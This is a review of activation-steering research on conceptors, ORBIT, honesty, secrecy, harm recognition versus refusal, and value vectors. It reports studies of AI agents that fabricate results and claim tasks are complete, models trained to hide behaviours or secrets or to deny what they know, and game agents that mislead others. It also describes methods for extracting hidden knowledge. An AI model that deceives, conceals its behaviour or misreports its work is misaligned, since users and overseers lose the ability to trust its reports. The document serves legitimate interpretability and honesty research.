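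A conceptor is a matrix that describes the region a set of activations occupies, including which directions they vary along. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, used conceptors in place of steering vectors. The method has four steps:

1. Record n activations from texts that show the concept and stack them as the rows of a matrix, X.
2. Calculate R = XᵀX / n, which shows how large the activations are along each direction and how the dimensions vary together.
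3. Calculate the conceptor, C = R(R + I/a²)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and a is the aperture, which sets how wide the region is.
4. Replace each new activation h with βCh, where β is the steering strength. A gentler version uses the blend (1 − β)h + βCh.

Along each main direction, C multiplies the activation by s / (s + 1/a²), where s is the average squared size of the recorded activations in that direction. This factor is close to 1 where the concept's recorded activations are large and close to 0 where they are small. Researchers call this a soft projection because it can keep part of a direction, while an ordinary projection either keeps a direction completely or removes it.

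In the secrecy example, the activations (−4, 1) and (4, 1) give s = 16 for the first number and s = 1 for the second. With a = 1, C multiplies the first number by 0.94 and the second by 0.5, so (2, 2) becomes (1.88, 1). The conceptor keeps most of the first number, which the average vector would not change. But it doesn't steer the model toward either way of keeping a secret. An activation of (−2, 2) becomes (−1.88, 1), so the model still leans the way it did before.

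In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested conceptors on sentiment, political leaning and depression. They built each conceptor from 100 contrast pairs, combining both ends of the concept, such as positive and negative sentences for sentiment. The table shows how often, across 500 prompts, the steered reply scored higher on the target than the unsteered reply to the same prompt. The additive figures are the better results from two methods that add a vector.

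| Concept | Gemma-2-2B, conceptor | Gemma-2-2B, additive | Gemma-2-9B, conceptor | Gemma-2-9B, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Depression | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Conceptors also produced fewer overlong replies. The researchers counted a setting as degenerate if its replies averaged more than twice the normal length. With the blended conceptor, 13 per cent of settings were degenerate, and with full replacement 38 per cent were, compared with 30 and 58 per cent for the two additive methods.

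However, both additive methods averaged the two ends of each concept together rather than taking an ordinary difference of means. Averaging removes most of the contrast between the ends. In a separate sentiment test, an ordinary vector succeeded on 64 per cent of positive prompts and the reversed vector on 72 per cent of negative ones, compared with 76 and 48 per cent for the conceptor. An engineer who knows which end they want may therefore do about as well with an ordinary vector.

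This limits how useful such a conceptor would be for honesty. If an engineer built it from both honest and deceptive text, it could strengthen whichever tendency the model already had. Using only honest text would avoid this but might miss the difference between honesty and deception. For sentiment in the Gemma models, the ten main directions from positive or negative text alone captured about 10 per cent of the difference of means, while those from both together captured at least 95 per cent.

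The results are mixed on whether one vector is too simple. Conceptors had the largest advantage at layers where the concept seemed to have several dimensions, and almost none where it was nearly one-dimensional. But they helped most with sentiment, which had the fewest estimated dimensions, and in the larger model they helped least with depression, which had the most. The estimates were very close, at 196.4 and 197.8 out of a possible 200 in Gemma-2-2B, so they may not be very informative about the concepts.

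### ORBIT

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, address a related problem, which is how to steer several traits at once. Adding their vectors together can fail because one is much longer than the others or because two partly cancel. In one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the vectors for sounding concise and sounding expert had a cosine similarity of −0.45. ORBIT rotates the activation instead:

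1. For each trait, calculate the difference of means, b, scaled to a length of 1, and a second direction that captures most of the remaining variation between contrast pairs.
2. Combine the directions for all the traits into one shared subspace, dropping any that are nearly redundant.
3. For each token and trait, calculate g = max(0, −h · b). This is zero if the activation already points towards the trait, and larger the more it points away.
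4. Multiply each b by its g and add the results to get a target direction. If every g is zero, leave the token alone.
5. Split the activation into the part inside the subspace and the part outside. Turn the inside part to face the target without changing its length, then add the outside part back.

Suppose two traits lie along the first two numbers of an activation, and the third number lies outside the subspace. For (−3, −4, 7), the values of g are 3 and 4, so the target direction is (0.6, 0.8). The part inside the subspace, (−3, −4), has length 5 and is rotated to (3, 4), giving (3, 4, 7). Both traits now point in the intended direction, and the third number and overall length are unchanged. If rotation alone is too weak, an optional last step adds a small push along the traits, which can change the length.

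The researchers compared ORBIT with ordinary steering on five tones, such as casual and cautious, and five traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how strongly it showed the target tone or trait. These are the average scores for steering one target at a time.

| Model | Tones, ordinary | Tones, ORBIT | Traits, ordinary | Traits, ORBIT |
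|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.75 | 6.11 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.88 | 7.03 | 2.89 | 3.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.80 | 6.14 | 2.20 | 2.91 |

ORBIT gained 0.15 to 0.36 points over ordinary steering for tones and 0.59 to 1.30 for traits. Even if traits are more abstract than tones, this is weak evidence that abstract concepts need more directions, because ORBIT steers a single trait by turning the activation towards the same kind of direction as ordinary steering, a difference of means. ORBIT also uses a second direction, but estimating it from 10, 50 or 150 contrast pairs made little difference to the scores, and Ghasemi and colleagues say the results don't depend much on it. They attribute the advantage to rotation, which can act at every layer without making activations longer, while ordinary steering acted at only one.

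The shared subspace matters more when there are several targets. The researchers tried to increase empathy and sycophancy together in Llama-3.2-3B. The sycophancy score was 1.94 without steering, and methods that rotated activations towards each trait separately never raised it above 2.00. ORBIT raised it to 3.44 and raised empathy from 6.75 to 8.75. An engineer could use the same approach for a concept with several parts. For honesty, "says nothing false" and "volunteers relevant facts" could be treated as separate traits instead of being averaged into one vector.

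ORBIT had only small effects on standard benchmarks. In Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on arithmetic word problems from GSM8K was 85 per cent with and without steering, and the largest fall on any of six short tests was 4 points. Steering abstract targets therefore doesn't always damage reasoning. The published Qwen scores compare ORBIT only with the unsteered model, so they don't show whether rotation kept the effects small.

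Ghasemi and colleagues also measured the similarity between vectors for 13 traits. Most pairs were close to right angles, but deception and dishonesty had a cosine similarity of 0.76, so pushing an activation 10 units towards deception also moves it 7.6 units towards dishonesty. Honesty and dishonesty had a similarity of about −0.52, where −1 would mean they were exact opposites. Pushing 10 units towards honesty therefore moves the activation 5.2 units away from dishonesty and about 8.5 units at right angles to it. This could mean that being honest involves more than not being dishonest. It could also be an effect of the prompts, since the researchers wrote a separate set for each trait.

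### Whether extra directions help abstract concepts more

If abstract concepts steer badly because one vector is too simple, using more directions should help abstract concepts more than concrete ones. Neither Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues nor Ghasemi and colleagues tested this, because all of their targets were abstract. In the closest comparison, Postmus and Abreu steered GPT-J to perform simple word tasks. Compared with the better additive method, their multi-direction method, conceptors, raised accuracy from 63.9 to 85.3 per cent at naming a country's capital and from 31.2 to 52.8 per cent at naming a word's opposite. The gains were almost identical, although capital cities are more concrete than the idea of an opposite. But both tasks involve relations between words, so the results are weak evidence about traits such as honesty.

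A direct test would involve steering matched sets of abstract and concrete concepts, using one, two and five directions from the same contrast pairs. Researchers would also need to add random directions for comparison, because any extra freedom to adjust the steering might improve the score. Contrast pairs designed to isolate one part of a concept would help show whether the problem is the number of directions or the choice of examples.

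Side effects could then help distinguish the two explanations. If steering damages reasoning because the vector describes honesty poorly, a better description should reduce the damage at the same level of honesty. If the model uses some of the same computations for honesty and reasoning, much of the damage should remain even when the directions describe honesty well.

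## Steering honesty, secrecy and harm

Steering has made models much more honest in several experiments, even when they were prompted to deceive. But honesty steering can also make a model reveal information it was instructed to keep secret, and the researchers measured few other behaviours, so they may have missed other side effects. On harm, researchers have mostly studied how models represent it, and there is almost no evidence on steering a model to keep a secret.

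### Separating the parts of each concept

Whether a statement is honest doesn't depend on whether it is true. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| The model believes | The model says | True? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced a test of honesty that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were no more honest.

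It can be hard to establish what a model believes. *Did you lie?* gives the example of a model trained to say the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned the answer as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of models with this kind of training and found only limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

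Harm also has three parts: recognising that something could cause harm, judging it to be wrong, and refusing to help. A model might recognise that boxing causes injuries, not judge it wrong, and help someone train for a match. For secrecy, the main distinction is between secrecy as a topic and the act of concealing something. Concealment also differs from lying because, as Anthropic notes in its work on lie detectors, a model can hide a great deal without saying anything false.

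Contrast pairs capture whatever differs between their two sides, so each of these parts needs its own pairs.

| Positive and negative texts | What the vector probably captures |
|---|---|
| True statements and false ones | Truth, as far as the model knows it |
| Replies that admit a known mistake and replies that hide it | Willingness to disclose, mixed with admitting fault |
| Harmful requests and harmless ones | Harmfulness, often mixed with refusal |
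| Refusals and answers to equally harmful requests | Refusal |
| Sentences about secrets and sentences about other things | The topic of secrecy |
| Replies that withhold a password and replies that reveal it | Concealment |

If the model always believes the right answer, truth and honesty vary together, so the pairs can't separate them. Harmfulness and refusal are just as easy to confuse. The "refusal" direction in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) is the difference between average activations on 450 harmful prompts and 450 harmless ones. A model with safety training usually refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so the direction could represent recognising harm, refusing, or both.

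### Steering towards honesty

The broadest set of honesty results comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. They paired prompts that describe the same mistake and differ only in a closing instruction to either report truthfully or deflect. The model has the relevant fact in both prompts, so the resulting steering vector shouldn't mainly represent knowledge. But it may represent admitting fault or following an instruction to deflect, as well as honesty.

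The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations and used its weights as the steering direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, this direction was close to the difference of means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. An activation's projection onto the direction shows how honest it looks, and the classifier supplies a boundary between honest and dishonest. The researchers used these scores in three steering methods:

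- The fixed method adds the same vector to every token.
- The target method moves only the tokens below the boundary, and sends them to a set point beyond the honest average.
- The mirror method also moves only the tokens below the boundary, but reflects each one across it, so tokens just below the boundary barely move.

Suppose honest replies average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, dishonest replies average −1, and the boundary is at 2. At a strength of 1, the methods would change two tokens as follows.

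| Method | Token that starts at 1 | Token that starts at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7 | 10 |
| Target | 6 | 4 |
| Mirror | 3 | 4 |

The best settings in the experiments were much stronger. For the target method, the best target was 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the researchers calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens.

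They then told Llama-3.3-70B to deflect in 112 new scenarios, and a judge model scored its replies from 0 to 100 for honesty and coherence. The table also shows Llama's scores on MASK and MMLU.

| Method | Honesty when told to deflect | Coherence | MASK honesty (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 53.6 | 82.2 |
| Fixed | 75 | 89 | 77.1 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 81.2 | 65.8 |
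| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 75.5 | 78.9 |

When told to be honest, the unsteered model scored 93 for honesty and 95 for coherence. The target method produced the most honest replies but badly damaged MMLU performance. The mirror method increased honesty less, but its losses elsewhere were small. The coherence scores are partly a result of selection, since the researchers considered only settings that kept at least 90 per cent of the coherence of the unsteered model when told to be honest.

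Steering did somewhat less damage in Qwen3.6-27B. The target method raised honesty from 31 to 66, and the mirror method raised it to 54. With both methods, coherence fell by no more than 2 points and MMLU accuracy stayed within about 2.5 points of normal. Steering towards honesty therefore does not always cause the damage seen in Llama.

Some of the improvement may come from weakening the instruction to deflect. When the researchers steered only the tokens of the reply, not the prompt, Llama's honesty reached just 38 to 42. Weakening the instruction is still useful to engineers who want to protect a model from malicious instructions, but a model that ignores an instruction to lie hasn't necessarily become more willing to say what it believes.

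Tests on models trained to conceal things avoid this problem. AuditBench is a collection of models with hidden behaviours that they have learned not to admit, which a second model, the investigator, tries to find. With the target or mirror method, the investigator found 83 to 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without steering and 35 to 39 per cent with an earlier honesty vector. Herbster and colleagues credit the improvement to both their steering methods and their new contrast pairs. In their blog post *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, they add that a direction from a single set of pairs is often not the best one, and describe building several sets for different ways of being dishonest.

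The vector also changed behaviour in Among Us, a game in which two impostors must deceive the other players, the crewmates. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with the target method and 80 per cent with the mirror method. The researchers attribute the increase to honesty rather than worse play, arguing that neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities. But the target method had clearly lowered this model's MMLU score, so the mirror method's result is the better evidence.

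Steering Llama towards honesty reduced other misaligned behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The researchers first gave the model further training on risky financial advice, after which 40.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Steering then raised its MASK score from 46.2 per cent to 79.4 with the target method and 74.6 with the mirror method, both above its score before the extra training. The share of misaligned answers fell to 24.2 per cent with the target method and 20.8 with the mirror method.

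The study's three benchmarks, including MMLU, measure general abilities and the quality of replies, but not refusal, sycophancy or bias. The third condition for clean steering therefore remains largely untested, even for the mirror method.

### Steering only when a model seems likely to deceive

An engineer can also decide whether to steer for a whole task rather than token by token. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Before Agent Tells The Lie* with Qwen3-14B working as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps using tools. Nobody told the agent to deceive, but each task contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. An honest agent reported the problem, while a deceptive one guessed or invented a result and presented the task as complete.

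The researchers trained a detector to compare the agent's activations with those from earlier honest and deceptive runs, using only the steps before the agent revealed whether it would be honest or deceptive. If the detector predicted deception, they added a difference-of-means vector at every layer. The test set had 250 honest runs and 250 deceptive ones. The table shows the results, and its last row is calculated from the published totals.

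| Group | Runs | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deceptive without steering | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Flagged, honest without steering | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Not flagged, so not steered | 236 | 202 | 34 | 0 |

Honest outcomes rose from 50.0 to 71.6 per cent. But 13 of the 48 honest runs that the detector wrongly flagged became deceptive when steered. Gating limited this damage by leaving most honest runs alone, though it also left 34 deceptive runs unsteered.

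Li and colleagues counted invalid runs but did not measure coherence or performance on other tasks. Every task contained an obstacle, so they also didn't test whether the steered agent would report failure on a task it could have completed. The vector might partly represent giving up, which could look like honesty in this experiment but would make the agent less useful in practice.

The detector also needs several steps to become accurate. Its average AUROC was 0.51 at the first step, barely better than chance, and reached 0.80 after ten steps. It might also work badly on unfamiliar tasks. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports that all five linear lie-detection probes it tested gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset. On such a dataset, a gate that relied on the probe would steer the honest cases and leave the deceptive ones unsteered.

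### Honesty at the expense of a secret

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested the target method in a game that rewards deception. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, a pair get 1 point each, and a larger group gets nothing. An agent that enters the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and it can warn the others, mislead them or say nothing.

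The researchers made Qwen3.6-27B the informed agent and used the honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues. They ran 49 games at each setting. The figures are percentages of games.

| Steering strength | Informed agent deceived others | Another agent entered the death room | Informed agent was alone with food |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86 | 92 | 80 |
| 0 | 67 | 80 | 76 |
| 12 | 35 | 69 | 71 |
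| 24 | 4 | 12 | 35 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

A steering strength of 0 still has an effect, because it moves dishonest-looking tokens to the honest average. At intermediate strengths, the agent often directed another player towards the death room and revealed the danger later in the same game. Adversarial honesty training, which changes the model's weights, reduced deception almost as far, to 6 per cent.

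The informed agent did worse as it became more honest. Casey and colleagues think this happened mainly because the other agents acted on its warnings before it could claim a room, but they can't rule out a loss of ability. They found no garbled messages in the games, but they had limited the agent's private notes to 300 characters. Without that limit, the notes became more repetitive as steering grew stronger. They didn't use a judge model to score coherence. The honesty result is strong, but it doesn't establish that the steering had no side effects.

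The informed agent was also told that its knowledge was secret, so steering made the model disclose something it had been asked to keep to itself. The researchers counted this as success because their definition of deception includes staying silent. Disclosure protects the other players in this game, but a company whose assistant holds customers' passwords would regard the same change as a serious side effect. This risk is easy to predict from the contrast pairs, because the honest replies disclosed information and the dishonest ones withheld it.

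### Why deception may be easier to disturb than honesty

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, had models choose between an honest and a deceptive option in dilemmas where choosing the honest option meant losing something, such as a pay rise if they admitted that a teammate did the work. The researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled the model's reasoning again, or added random noise to its activations. All three changes turned deceptive answers into honest ones more often than the reverse.

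The researchers suggest that honest answers occupy a larger and more connected region of the model's activations than deceptive ones. To test this, they took the activations just before two honest answers, or two deceptive ones, and moved gradually from one to the other. Gemma-3-12B kept its answer along all 192 paths between honest answers, but along only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive ones. Qwen-3-4B kept its answer along every path of both kinds, and a small difference appeared only when the researchers added noise.

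The models chose honesty about 80 per cent of the time, which could explain part of the difference in how often answers changed. If a disturbance made a model choose again at random with those odds, 80 per cent of deceptive answers would become honest and only 20 per cent of honest answers would become deceptive, without any special geometry. The paths in Gemma are better evidence, because each began and ended at an answer the model had already settled on.

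If deception is less stable, steering towards honesty should require less strength than steering towards deception, and should therefore have fewer side effects. A model steered towards deception might also drift back to honesty unless the steering continued. Yuan and colleagues added noise, not steering vectors, so these are still predictions. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards deception and related behaviours with some success, so a model can be steered towards deception even if it is less stable. The unsteered model in Four Bridges deceived others in 86 per cent of games, so honesty isn't the usual outcome everywhere.

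The finding also makes it especially important to compare honesty vectors with random ones. Some of the 121 deceptive runs that Li and colleagues corrected might have become honest under any disturbance of the same size. None of the three honesty-steering studies seems to report this comparison. Random disturbance is unlikely to explain the whole effect in Four Bridges, where deception fell steadily to zero, but it could explain part of a smaller improvement.

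### Recognising harm, judging it wrong and refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the reply, which comes from the chat format. They included harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those just before the reply grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

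Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

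The second result is harder to interpret than the first because the researchers counted "No" as a refusal, although it was also the right answer for a harmless request. The refusal direction might have made "No" more likely regardless of how the model judged harm. When Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried to repeat the steering in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, the harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23 per cent at first, but none in a test that compared it with a random vector of the same length.

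Other work still supports a separation between detecting harm and refusing. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the change in activations during refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer. The model detected harm in its middle layers and produced the refusal in later ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that when models comply with harmful requests in languages such as Swahili and Khmer, they represent the harm but fail to act on it.

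Reblitz-Richardson also separated refusal from moral judgement. Using 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3-7B, the researcher copied part of the model's activity from one request to the other. Restricting the copy to directions associated with moral content shows what fraction of the full effect those directions account for.

| Number of moral directions copied | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
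|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The effect on moral judgement kept growing as the researcher added more of these directions, while the effect on refusal levelled off after three. A single direction for harm accounted for 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as all 16 moral directions together. OLMo seems to refuse mainly when it detects signs of harm, without using most of what it represents about right and wrong. With only 42 pairs, however, the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero.

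In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement. Deleting Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75 to 60.4 per cent, while deleting random directions left it at about 74.7. In OLMo, the same kind of deletion stopped refusals but lowered moral accuracy by only 2 points.

This finding could explain why, in SteeringSafety, steering against refusal badly damaged Llama's answers to moral dilemmas but hardly affected Qwen's. If Llama uses much of the same information for refusing and for answering moral dilemmas, changing one would change the other. The finding is among the better evidence that shared machinery causes side effects, because random deletions of the same size did not do the same damage. But it points to shared machinery for moral judgement, not general reasoning, and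 the amount of sharing varies between models even though the concepts are equally abstract.

An engineer who wants a model to avoid harm therefore has to choose which part to steer. A refusal vector might make a model decline without recognising any danger, and a test that counts only refusals would miss this. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images, scores the two separately:

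| | Refuses | Helps |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Misses the harm | Blind refusal | Deflection |

Steering the recognition of harm may be more selective, since Ong and colleagues found that a vector for detecting harmful intent affected only 9 other behaviours in one model. But recognising harm isn't enough if the model still helps. *HARC* (2026) uses further training to link the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability. Entanglement between concepts can therefore be desirable.

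### Secrecy as concealment

There seems to be no published test that steers a model towards keeping a secret and then measures both whether it succeeds and what else changes. The nearest evidence comes from models that learned concealment through training. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They extended this to three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025):

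- a word, such as "gold", that the model hints at
- an encoded instruction that the model follows but won't reveal
- the user's gender, which the model uses in its advice but denies knowing

These models show that a model can use information while hiding it. The researchers could often find traces of the secret in the activations, such as words related to women even as the model denied knowing that the user was female. But the direction that represents a hidden fact is different from one that makes the model hide it. Adding a vector for "gold" would probably make the model talk about gold instead of keeping it secret.

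The methods that revealed secrets best didn't use the model's activations. One was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, on the idea that it has learned to keep secrets as an assistant and may not do so when it writes as someone else. If so, a vector built from the assistant's replies might capture part of the assistant role as well as concealment.

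Some ordinary models also conceal things. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Cywiński, 2026) studied Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answer correctly. The most reliable ways to get more truthful answers were removing the chat format, showing the model examples in the prompt, and further training on general honesty data; steering was not among them. These models both conceal and lie, as does the model that denies knowing the user's gender, so contrast pairs built from their replies would mix the two behaviors.

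The password example shows how to keep them apart. Suppose the password is "heron" and a user asks for it.

| Reply | Keeps the secret? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| "It's heron." | No | Yes |
| "I can't share that." | Yes | Yes |
| "There is no password." | Yes | No |

Pairs contrasting the first two replies would isolate concealment, because both are honest, whereas pairs contrasting the first and third would produce a vector that also favours lying. The same three replies could test whether an honesty vector is safe to use. If steering changed "There is no password" to "I can't share that", the model would have become more honest and still kept the secret. If steering produced "It's heron" instead, the vector would favour disclosure. This is a real possibility given how existing honesty vectors were built.

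## Steering values such as security, benevolence and integrity

Some side effects of steering a model towards a value follow from the meaning of the value. Steering towards security, for example, should also weaken the model's preference for novelty. Such changes are hard to tell apart from those caused by faults in the vector. In one recent experiment, the vectors for 21 values were nearly identical, and making them more distinct did not let the researchers control each value separately.

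### Values on a circle

Most of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, and opposite ones conflict. The values form four groups, and hedonism is on the border between two of them, openness to change and self-enhancement.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
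| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience both of these conflicts. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), Schwartz cites supporting evidence from 82 countries, though individuals differ a good deal in which values they put first.

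Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to start a business. A model steered towards security will probably recommend keeping the job, giving less weight to stimulation and self-direction. The model can't recommend both choices, so a test that counted every change in another value as damage would wrongly include an intended effect of the steering vector. It would be a fault, though, if the same vector made the model miscalculate how long the user's savings would last.

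The test for side effects therefore has to be slightly different when the target is a value. Steering should make the model favour the target over values on the opposite side of the circle when they conflict, but leave unrelated abilities unchanged. A security vector that made a model more adventurous would be suspicious even if the model scored well on questions about security. Steering also shouldn't change responses that don't involve a choice between these values. For example, steering towards security shouldn't make a model discourage someone from trying a new soup recipe.

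### Whether steering vectors form the circle

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the steering vectors for different values have the relationships that Schwartz's theory predicts. It used a list of 20 values, which splits some of Schwartz's original ten (benevolence, for example, becomes "caring" and "dependability"). The dataset has 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. Most of the examples come from arguments that people had already labelled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers.

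The researchers sampled 200 examples for each value and built vectors with seven steering methods. They then compared the vectors with the circle in four steps:

1. Subtract the average of all 20 vectors from each vector, and scale the result to a length of 1.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which gives 190 similarities.
3. Place the 20 values 18 degrees apart on a circle. The expected similarity of two values is cos(18° × number of steps between them).
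4. Correlate the measured similarities with the expected ones.

For benevolence as caring, the theory predicts these similarities:

| Compared with | Steps apart | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence as dependability | 1 | 0.95 |
| Tradition | 5 | 0 |
| Power as dominance | 10 | −1 |

The results depended heavily on the method. The first four methods below compute a vector from differences between activations, while the last three search for a vector that makes the desired answer more likely. The figures are rank correlations with the circle.

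| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Curved path (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Preference optimisation (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Answer optimisation (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
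| Simulated training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| No steering, raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Even the best result is moderate. The linear correlation for the same vectors was also 0.51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in their similarities. The match was better in larger models. For difference-of-means vectors, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. The match was worse after instruction tuning, which matters because most people use instruction-tuned models.

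Vectors optimised for behaviour showed almost no sign of the circle. Any direction that produces the right answer satisfies their training objective, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent the value. In Qwen, these vectors steered nearly as well as the others, raising the choice of the target answer by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 to 11.7. In Llama, they raised it by only 6.0 to 7.5 points, while three of the four other methods raised it by 17.6 to 19.9. Abootorabi and colleagues stress that the behaviour-optimised vectors steered about as well as the others, but in Llama the vectors that matched the circle mostly steered better.

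Some of the match may come from the examples, because one argument can carry labels for several values. Neighbouring values probably share more arguments than distant ones, which would make their vectors similar. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation for difference-of-means vectors fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama, though about half the examples in that test still had several labels. The pattern remained with new examples and after complete rewording, so it doesn't depend on particular phrases.

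Subtracting the average in step 1 also means that vectors can match the circle well and still have nearly the same effect on the model. Suppose there were only two values, with the vector (1, 10) for caring and (−1, 10) for dominance. Their average is (0, 10), and subtracting it leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are exact opposites, as the theory predicts. But the engineer adds the original vectors to the model, and those have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

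The researchers steered towards each value and measured how often the model chose the answers for each of the other 19. They grouped the effects by distance around the circle and expected the benefit to shrink as distance grew. A score of 1 would mean that it shrank steadily. The four methods based on activation differences scored 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. The three optimised methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama, where they tended to help opposite values more than neighbouring ones.

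These scores are relative, because the researchers first removed the average effect of each steered value and each measured value. If steering towards benevolence raised universalism by 14 points and power by 6, against an average of 10, power would score as a 4-point drop even though the model chose it more often than before. The transfer results show that steering favours neighbouring values over opposite ones, but they don't show whether opposite values fall.

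Across methods and models, a closer match with the circle predicted this pattern of transfer somewhat better than success on the target did. This is a weaker claim than saying that a particular pair of vectors predicts a particular side effect. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity between vectors predicts individual side effects poorly.

### Vectors that mostly mean "comply"

Companies usually want an assistant to follow several values at once. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 organisational values, including integrity, confidentiality and innovation, using workplace scenarios labelled with the values that apply to each.

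For the first contrast pairs, the model wrote two responses to each scenario, one upholding all the relevant values and one violating them all. The vector for each value was the average difference between the two responses across scenarios labelled with that value. The 21 vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.94 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.91 in Mistral-7B and 0.94 in Phi-3.5-mini. Each had mainly captured the difference between upholding and violating values in general.

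To see why this is a problem, suppose the integrity and confidentiality vectors each have length 1, and an engineer pushes an activation 10 units along the integrity vector.

| | Cosine of 0.92 | Cosine of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the confidentiality vector | 9.2 units | 3.0 units |
| Movement at right angles to it | 3.9 units | 9.5 units |
| Movement along each vector after pushing 10 units along both | 19.2 units | 13.0 units |
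| Push needed to move 10 units along integrity and none along confidentiality | 25.5 units | 10.5 units |

The integrity and confidentiality vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so most of a push towards integrity is also a push towards confidentiality. Adding both vectors nearly doubles the movement along each, so a strength that was safe for one vector could make the text incoherent. An engineer could remove the overlap, but would then need a push two and a half times as large to get the same movement towards integrity.

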